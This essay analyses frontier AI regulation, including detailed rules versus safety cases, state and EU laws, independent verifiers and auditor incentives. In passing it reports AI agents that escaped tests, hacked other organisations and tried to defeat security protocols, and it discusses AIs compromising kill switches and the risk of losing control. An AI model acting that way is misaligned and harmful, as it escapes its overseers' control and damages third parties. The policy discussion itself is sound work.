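The small number of frontier AI developers counts less against detailed rules than it first seems to, because *n* is the number of decisions, and a few companies can make many of them. Buhl and colleagues treated the small number of developers as a reason to prefer safety cases. But the Commons committee wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially, which could happen several times a year for each system. The number of decisions also depends on how long the rule lasts before someone has to rewrite it.

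Suppose a detailed rule on testing costs $20 million more to write than a broad duty and saves $1 million per assessment. It would pay for itself after 20 assessments, which would take one year with five developers each doing four a year. If the rule stays sound for three years, it covers 60 assessments and saves a net $40 million. If new research makes it obsolete after six months, it covers only ten and loses $10 million, not counting any harm from the outdated tests. In an industry of 1,000 similar firms, the same rule would pay for itself within days, so its short life would hardly matter. With so few AI developers, a detailed rule can still be worth writing, but only if it lasts a long time.

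These calculations leave out the size of the possible harm, which could outweigh all the administrative costs. In Kaplow's account, courts decide what a broad duty requires after someone has acted, which is too late if the act might kill thousands of people. Safety-case regulation mostly avoids this problem because the regulator decides before release. But when the developer starts spending money on training, it still doesn't know what the regulator will accept. Ball made roughly this complaint about the American government in 2026.

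Kaplow also noted that a broad duty can become a rule through precedent, once a court has decided the first case. Something similar would probably happen with safety cases, because developers would copy those a regulator had already accepted. A government that declines to write detailed requirements may therefore end up with ones written by whichever company applied first. This seems a stronger argument for public standards than the savings on enforcement, at least where the government could have written tolerable standards itself. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing its reasons and saying when it expects to ask for more.

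### What a government can specify now

A duty to report serious accidents doesn't go out of date when someone invents a better way to train a model. It therefore avoids the main objection to public rules, which is that they lock in poor practices. A law requiring reinforcement learning from human feedback would have done so because it would have prescribed a training method.

California's latest proposals are mostly requirements of this more durable kind. Newsom commissioned them in September 2026 through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that tried to defeat companies' security protocols. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the proposals with advice from four outside experts, and Newsom released them on 18 November. The press release, the Governor of California's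 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards" for all AI companies. It is a partisan document from a likely presidential candidate, and accuses Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set mandatory requirements for safety, security and transparency, but licensed independent bodies would turn them into testing procedures. The state would also refer to national and international standards instead of writing all of its own.

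The table separates what a government could plausibly write into law today from what it would have to leave to others. It draws on the Californian and British proposals, but the division is an interpretation.

| Subject | What a government could specify now | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Which harms count, how likely they may be, and how sure the developer must be | The argument that a particular system is within the limit |
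| Incidents | Which events to report, to whom, and how quickly | How the developer detects them |
| Shutdown | A duty to demonstrate that the developer can stop its system | The mechanism |
| AI systems that do AI research | Disclosure of the computing power used, and possibly a cap | How to organise the research within the cap |
| Dangerous capabilities | A duty to test before release and after major changes | The tests, tools and number of attempts |
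| Training | Very little | Nearly everything |

Incident reporting rules are the easiest of these to write. The Californian recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials can choose a deadline without understanding a model, but they also have to choose the right events to cover, and California's existing law shows how this can go wrong. According to CalMatters, companies have to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", and advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold that would cover more incidents like the recent ones in which AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Even a simple rule can entrench a mistake, although lawmakers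 can correct a definition more easily than developers can rebuild a system.

It is hard to ensure that an AI model can be shut down. California would require developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down, and would let officials order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. An inspector could watch a company switch off a model on its own servers, but Wiblin describes the plan as requiring kill switches that the companies' own AIs can't compromise, and a routine drill can't establish that. The Commons committee also heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. For those models, the government would have to act before release.

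A regulator can easily write a risk limit, but checking whether a developer meets it is very hard. As Buhl and colleagues' one-in-ten-million example showed, a developer can't confirm such a figure by observation, so the regulator would still have to judge a complicated argument. The savings Kaplow describes therefore don't apply here, and the reason for a public limit is still the political one. Governments have so far found it easier to define the harm than the probability. Jefferson Public Radio describes California's current definition of catastrophic risk as an event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. That definition establishes which disasters matter, but a company couldn't determine from it whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event was acceptable.

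The most unusual proposal is a cap on computing power for AI systems that do AI research, which addresses the worry that AI could design its own successors faster than people can supervise them. Officials could impose a cap without knowing how to make the research safe, because it limits only the amount of computing power used. They would still have to decide which work counts as research done by AI, since a company's engineers and its AI systems often work on the same project. A limit that made sense this year might also be far too high or too low after the next improvement in efficiency, so a cap would go out of date sooner than a reporting deadline.

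Supporters of public rules have further answers to the lock-in objection. A rule can set a minimum and leave developers free to do more, although a compulsory but useless test still uses up staff and computing power. A legislature can also make a rule expire after two years unless it votes to renew it. Waiting has risks too. CalMatters notes that Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and a kill switch, then asked his agencies for similar measures two years later, after the hacking incidents. It is unclear whether the bill would have prevented those incidents, since a company can shut down its agents only after noticing what they are doing. But the kill-switch requirement did not become obsolete in those two years, whereas a rule about training might have.

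The new recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December 2026, adopts them. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", both of which are among the easier measures in the table.

### Public limits with private evidence

The Commons committee would leave developers considerable freedom to choose their methods. According to SCL, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their own safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Independent experts would scrutinise a mandatory safety assessment before deployment, and some safeguards would also apply during development. The plan resembles safety-case regulation with a publicly chosen limit on risk. The committee and supporters of safety cases therefore disagree much less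 about who should specify practices than the phrase "public standards" suggests.

The committee insists that the regulator should be separate from the AI Security Institute, which at present depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The new regulator could demand independent verification, pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. One reason for separating them is that developers may speak more freely to scientists who can't punish them. Another is that the institute would help ministers set the limits, and if it also enforced them, it might be slow to admit that its advice had been bad. The disadvantage is that both bodies would need the same scarce experts, and a regulator without enough of them would have to ask the institute when to use its powers.

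Letting developers choose their own methods also weakens the argument from uniformity. If ministers set one limit but each developer uses its own tests to show compliance, the public still can't easily compare companies. A regulator could require every developer to run a common set of tests alongside its own, and publish the results without treating a pass as proof of safety. A mediocre common test would then do less damage, because passing it wouldn't be enough to get a model approved.

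## The case for independent verifiers

Independent verifiers are outside bodies that test a developer's systems or check its safety claims. Their supporters say that experts can work for these bodies instead of for a developer or a government, an option that the arguments for developers and for public authorities both leave out. A regulator that can't recruit enough specialists could rely on a verifier that has them. The verifier would have no model to sell, and so no commercial reason to rush a release.

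An independent verifier can pay more than the civil service and change its methods without waiting for a legislature. If it works with several developers, it can also compare their safeguards, which no single developer can do. But it sees only what developers show it unless the law gives it access, and it needs a source of income. It also has to compete for the same small group of researchers with developers, who pay much more than anyone else.

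Supporters disagree about how much of the work to hand over. The table compares three designs.

| Design | What the outsider does | What the developer decides | Who picks the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Writes and enforces detailed requirements that meet the government's targets | Which licensed body will regulate it | The developer |
| Industry-funded standards body | Sets the tests and runs them | How to build a model that passes | Nobody, because there is only one |
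| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Check the developer's practices, often with tests of their own | The practices | Usually the developer |

### Private regulators with public targets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the most ambitious design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits. Each developer buys regulatory services from one of these regulators, which oversees the developer directly and might use benchmarks, risk assessment tools or a protocol for attacking the model to find its faults. In banking, for example, the government might set a minimum level of consumer access to credit, and private regulators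 would work out what banks had to do to reach it.

The market is meant to attract money and talent into inventing better ways to regulate. This partly answers the objection that public rules lock in poor practices, because two private regulators can try different tests and either can drop a test that proves useless. Private regulators would presumably compete on price and on how little they disrupt a developer's work. Hadfield and Clark do not want them to compete on how well they achieve public goals, since all of them have to meet the government's targets.

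The design depends on the government noticing when a private regulator misses its targets, which is very hard if the target is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose five developers each run one model, and all five choose the same careless private regulator, which approves models that each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster per year. After ten years, there is a 95 per cent chance that no disaster has happened. The careless regulator's record would then look the same as that of a rival whose models were a hundred times safer. The government would have to judge private regulators on something else, such as near misses or the quality of their tests, and would need officials who understand those tests. *Regulatory Markets* accepts that governments must build the expertise to evaluate results and must make the threat of losing a licence realistic. The design therefore reduces the number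 of experts a government needs, but the government would still need some.

It is also unclear whether there would be much of a market for private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, asks whether developers' employees would leave to found regulatory start-ups, and whether those start-ups could survive or avoid being bought by AI companies. It also considers whether existing institutions would divide the business instead. A handful of frontier developers might support only two or three private regulators, each of which would badly need to keep its clients.

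### One standards body for the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a single verifier, which would avoid competition between verifiers. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under US government oversight. According to TechCentral, the body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception and risky autonomous behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.

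Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved effective, developers would have to pass them to deploy a frontier model in the United States, wherever they had built it. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI reacted favourably within about a day.

This is close to rule-based regulation in which experts write the rules. Developers would know the tests in advance, which would answer Dean Ball's complaint that nobody knew what a company had to do to get its model released. The experts could presumably also revise a test much faster than a legislature could. But like anyone who writes rules, they could only test for what they thought of. In the crisis that prompted the proposal, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon got around one of its safeguards. By Anthropic's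 account, the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. It is unclear whether a standard test would have included that request.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to the voluntary stage. He points out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and says that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". A developer that expected to fail could decline to submit its model, or stop paying. If the tests became compulsory, no developer could escape them by going to a more lenient tester. The industry as a whole would still fund the body, so developers together could press for easier tests even if none could do so alone. The independent majority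 on the board is meant to prevent this, but whether it would depends heavily on who appoints those members, which Hassabis has not settled.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

Auditors and evaluators usually check practices that the developer has chosen, so they are natural reviewers for safety cases. An outside evaluator may choose its own tests when reviewing one, but the developer still decides how to train the model and which safeguards to add.

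An embedded evaluator works with the developer continuously and has roughly the access of an employee, whereas a conventional auditor visits, examines documents and leaves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic committed on its own to using embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. He also wants legislation to include them, along with requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. Embedding could reduce the developer's knowledge advantage more than either of the other designs, because an evaluator inside the company can see problems during training, before there is a finished model to submit. So far the arrangement depends on a promise by the company being evaluated, which could withdraw access.

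Even an outside investigator may need a developer's help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free credits for running AI models, which METR used in the investigation. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong, but if an investigator can't afford its own tools, the company under investigation can limit the work by limiting what it pays for.

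### California's two laws

California has gone further than any other US state in regulating the verifiers themselves. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.

SB 813 began much closer to a regulatory market. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a March 2025 version in which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give civil immunity for harms the models caused. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the private bodies would have set their own requirements and withdrawn certification from models that failed them. A version of the bill also required courts to presume, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise,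 that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Developers would therefore have had a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier.

Legislators dropped the certification and the legal protection. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not require any developer to hire a verifier. It requires a state agency to decide who qualifies as a verifier and to write procedures for suspending verifiers that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their work. Applicants must state which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so the state approves the verifiers but leaves them to write the tests. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

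AB 1405 covers a wider group. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 auditors must register before they can sell audits of the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which it has a financial interest that could impair its objectivity. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. In the final version the ban applies only during the audit, so an auditor can still use the audit to impress a company and apply for a job there soon afterwards.

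Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes some stricter provisions that bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who held material responsibility for the subject under review at the company in the previous 12 months. Newsom's executive order of September 2026 brought parts of both laws forward to 2027 and asked experts to consider placing verifiers permanently inside frontier companies.

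Those experts included Hadfield. The November recommendations call for baseline standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would also consider having officials assign evaluations to verifiers, instead of letting AI companies hire them.

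Hadfield and Clark's design includes both public standards and licensed private verifiers, but having the state assign verifiers to developers would remove the market. Verifiers would no longer gain by being lenient, or by being cheap or convenient for developers. The state would then need another way to reward them for inventing better tests.

### Who picks and pays the verifier

The state is considering assigning verifiers to developers because developers currently choose and pay the people who check them. SB 813 allows developers to do this if the fee is a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result. These conditions bar developers from paying more for a favorable report, but a verifier that writes a damaging one can still lose next year's contract.

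In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, quotes evaluators as saying of AI companies, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. His admission is significant because it goes against his own organisation's interest. But he didn't say that METR or anyone else had changed a finding because of this pressure.

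More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking AI companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their reports and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each company give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

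### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether such reforms work comes from pollution control in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

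The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half of them for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the agency would check.
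- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

The other factories kept the old system, and towards the end the same agency checked a sample of their readings too. In that group, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. Factories also reported paying less for an audit, on average, than a proper one would usually have cost, so some auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

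Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the factories in the new one. This suggests that the problem was the old system's incentives, and that dishonest auditors did not need to be replaced with honest ones.

Factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings normally vary), and the dirtiest factories cut the most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. Better audits would probably have done much less if the regulator had been unwilling to punish anyone.

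Duflo and colleagues introduced all their reforms at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. A government that copied only the central fund, or only the random assignment, might get a much smaller effect.

This result makes California's laws look weaker, because Gujarat's old system already had many similar protections. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, almost a third of the audits were false passes. California has added registration and rules on conflicts of interest, but developers still hire their own verifiers. Having the state assign verifiers would address the problem more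 directly, especially if the state also repeated some of the tests.

### Would it work for AI?

An example with invented numbers shows why repeating the tests matters. Suppose a verifier has five clients and expects each to be worth $10 million over the next few years. An honest but damaging report makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, at an expected cost of $3 million. If the state catches a false pass and revokes the verifier's licence, the verifier loses all five clients, worth $50 million. The verifier is therefore better off financially being honest only if the chance of getting caught and losing the licence is above 6 per cent.

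That seems an easy target, since Gujarat's agency checked a fifth of the readings. But if only three organisations in the country can evaluate a frontier model, revoking one licence removes a third of its capacity, so officials might prefer to issue a warning. Having few clients also increases the pressure on a verifier. A verifier with 500 clients could easily manage without one of them, while the verifier in the example would lose a fifth of its business. If the state assigned and paid verifiers, they would lose no income by writing a damaging report, and even a small chance of losing their licence would give them a reason to be honest.

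Checking a verifier's work is harder for AI than for pollution. A second technician can measure the same chemical at the same pipe and compare the results. A second team can also rerun a test of whether a model can write malicious code, if the developer preserves that version of the model. But two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a safety case supports its conclusion, so a regulator that punished every disagreement would encourage verifiers to guess what the other team would say.

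A regulator could test verifiers by planting faults for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a developer train a model with a hidden dangerous ability, then include that model among those that verifiers examine. Because the regulator would know the ability was there, a verifier that missed it could not defend the miss as a matter of professional judgement. The test would only measure how well verifiers find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, which may not be the kinds that matter most.

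Embedded evaluators may also lose their impartiality. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. They found that better incentives can change auditors' behaviour, but Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each factory. An evaluator who works beside a developer's staff every day will learn far more about the model, and will probably also make friends there. Rotating evaluators between companies would weaken those ties, but would sacrifice some of the knowledge that made embedding worthwhile.

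## How laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 divide the task

Lawmakers who have regulated frontier AI so far have mostly told developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. California did this first, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. The European Union asks for more, and its regulator can order a developer to change its practices. Several bills in the US Congress would let the federal government suspend a dangerous model, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

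### California's SB 53

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law makes them compulsory.

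The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for recognising a dangerous model, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The legislature set a deadline for reporting serious incidents but did not write any thresholds, tests or safeguards.

SB 53 also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", with the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, only determines which risks the framework must address. The law does not forbid a company from releasing a model that carries such a risk. A framework that accepted a one in 100 chance of catastrophe per year would be alarming, but the company would not breach SB 53 by publishing and following it.

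The developer also produces the evidence. By the time it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models.

California's law gives nobody a duty to judge whether a large developer's safety framework is good enough. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer.

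The attorney general could perhaps challenge a very thin framework, because the law penalises failure to publish a "compliant document". A framework that skipped one of the ten subjects would clearly not comply, but one that covered all ten badly probably would comply, since the company has to describe its approach and does not have to show that it works. A court might read the requirement more broadly.

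Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a particular test before every release risks a penalty if it skips the test once. It would risk very little by committing to "appropriate testing" instead. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

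*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, offers the best defence of this arrangement. They say it eases the choice between locking in bad rules and leaving people unprotected, because it produces evidence for later laws. It trusts companies to design their own practices and lets government bodies verify what the companies claim. They don't think SB 53 should be California's last word on the subject. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives developers' reports.)

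The text of SB 53 is weaker on the "verify" half of "trust but verify." A false claim about a test result is punishable, so the attorney general has something to check. Developers must also keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, and an investigator could presumably obtain them. But the state has no routine access to the models, and confirming that a company did what it described doesn't show whether those practices were adequate.

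### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that its obligations were not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection led to the amendments she signed in March 2026, which replaced the original text with one close to California's. Under the amended law, companies supply the specifics.

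Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a description of how the company "approaches" the ten subjects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" them. New York's attorney general would therefore have a better case against a company that published only generalities, though a detailed account of a weak practice would still comply.

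New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and charges large developers for the cost. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement's listed contents are names, addresses, major owners and people to contact. They include nothing about safety, so the filing requirement is not a safety licence.

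The office can write rules to implement the law, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. But the extra requirements the law mentions all concern reporting and publication, such as making companies send their frameworks to the office. An ambitious official could probably use the authority to define how much detail a framework needs, but it would be hard to justify using it to prescribe tests or reject a company's thresholds as too lax.

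Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have a framework covering the same ten subjects and hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. California's SB 813 approves verifiers but does not require developers to hire one.

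The auditor needs less of that expertise than one might expect. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 95 per cent on a test of how well it can help with biological weapons, but most experts think the danger starts at 60 per cent. The company releases a model that scores 80 per cent without the safeguards. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the score and followed its own rule. The auditor would therefore report no deviation, because the Act does not require the report to judge whether the 95 per cent threshold was sensible.

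Auditors in Illinois will compare a developer's conduct with a document that the developer wrote, whereas auditors in Gujarat compared a factory's emissions with a legal limit. The Illinois developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result.

These audits could still catch a company that announces safeguards and never builds them, or one whose safety staff have no real authority. But the state may learn less than the auditor, who can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The law entitles state officials to the audit report only "with redactions", which the developer makes to protect such things as trade secrets and cybersecurity.

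### The European Union

Unlike the three state laws, the EU's AI Act imposes a duty to reduce the risk itself. This duty applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. This is principle-based regulation, because the Act doesn't specify which evaluations or mitigations are enough.

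In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that gives more detail on how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other adequate way.

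The experts who wrote the Code therefore specified the process, and each developer specifies the tests, safeguards and risk limits within it. The Commission is the reviewer and has powers that no American state has under the three laws. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

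The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so it may be reviewing a system that millions of people already use.

### One duty on its way into a company document

OpenAI published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet both California's law and the European Code, as OpenAI (2026) explained at the time. The duty to describe capability thresholds shows how much the company decides between the statute and the release of a model:

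1. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows several tiers but doesn't say where they should be.
2. OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyber-attacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
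3. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that serve as proxies for these tiers. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but the framework does not list the tests or the scores.
4. OpenAI then decides whether the model has reached the tier, using what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".
5. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework gives no figure for an acceptable level.

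This probably satisfies SB 53. It has some substance, since OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. An attorney general could easily prove a breach if OpenAI had run no tests at all, but would have trouble with the last three steps, because it would be very hard to show that OpenAI had made the wrong holistic judgement.

The duty to cover outside evaluation became even weaker. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties, and OpenAI's framework states that the company "may" seek input from external experts, so OpenAI could release a model without consulting any and still comply with that sentence. An Illinois auditor checking the same wording would have no deviation to report.

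The 30-day rule, by contrast, survived almost intact. OpenAI promises to publish material updates in a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days.

OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach and which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has two documents as well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept another "for real". A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two, since it may want to experiment with practices that no law requires, and legal definitions may not suit its research. But SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a company that puts its more ambitious promises in a separate document can probably break them without facing that penalty.

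### Safety cases and the power to reject

None of these laws requires a full safety case. The three states require developers to describe their process and summarize its results, but not to argue from those results that the system is safe enough.

The European Code comes closest to requiring a safety case. OpenAI's framework is also the public summary of the document the company prepares under the Code. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting two recognisable parts of a safety case: why a particular model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. OpenAI also promises to update its report on a model if it has reason to believe the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined.

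Under the EU's system, the developer still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, whereas Buhl and colleagues expected a regulator to set it when safety cases formed part of regulation. The developer can also release the model before the regulator has accepted its safety argument. If that argument is unconvincing, the Commission may start asking questions, whereas a nuclear regulator would refuse a licence.

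The European Commission can conclude that a developer's measures don't meet the duty to mitigate systemic risk, and require better ones. Authorities in California, New York and Illinois can punish a developer for a missing document, a misleading statement or a broken promise, but they have no express power to reject a complete, honest framework because its thresholds are too high.

### Federal proposals

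The American federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The companies still specify practices under the accord, and nobody can fine them for ignoring it.

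Anthropic's draft bill would go further. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

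This puts the burden of proof on the department, whereas a safety case puts it on the developer. Suppose evaluators can't tell whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, because they don't trust the available tests. If a safety case were required, the model would stay unreleased because the developer hadn't shown that it was safe. Under the bill, the department would have to persuade a judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, and the evaluators' uncertainty would help the developer.

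Ball complained that nobody knew what standard a company had to meet when the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable model. That complaint supports a reasonable argument for involving a judge, which would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. Anthropic has an interest in that protection, but so do its competitors.

The bill is also narrower than the policy framework Anthropic published in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei then wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risk. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months.

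On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives them as follows:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before a general release.
- A government body, or third parties it approves, would test models and audit developers. Following clear procedures, the authorities could block a release, further training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
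- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the authorities could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards.

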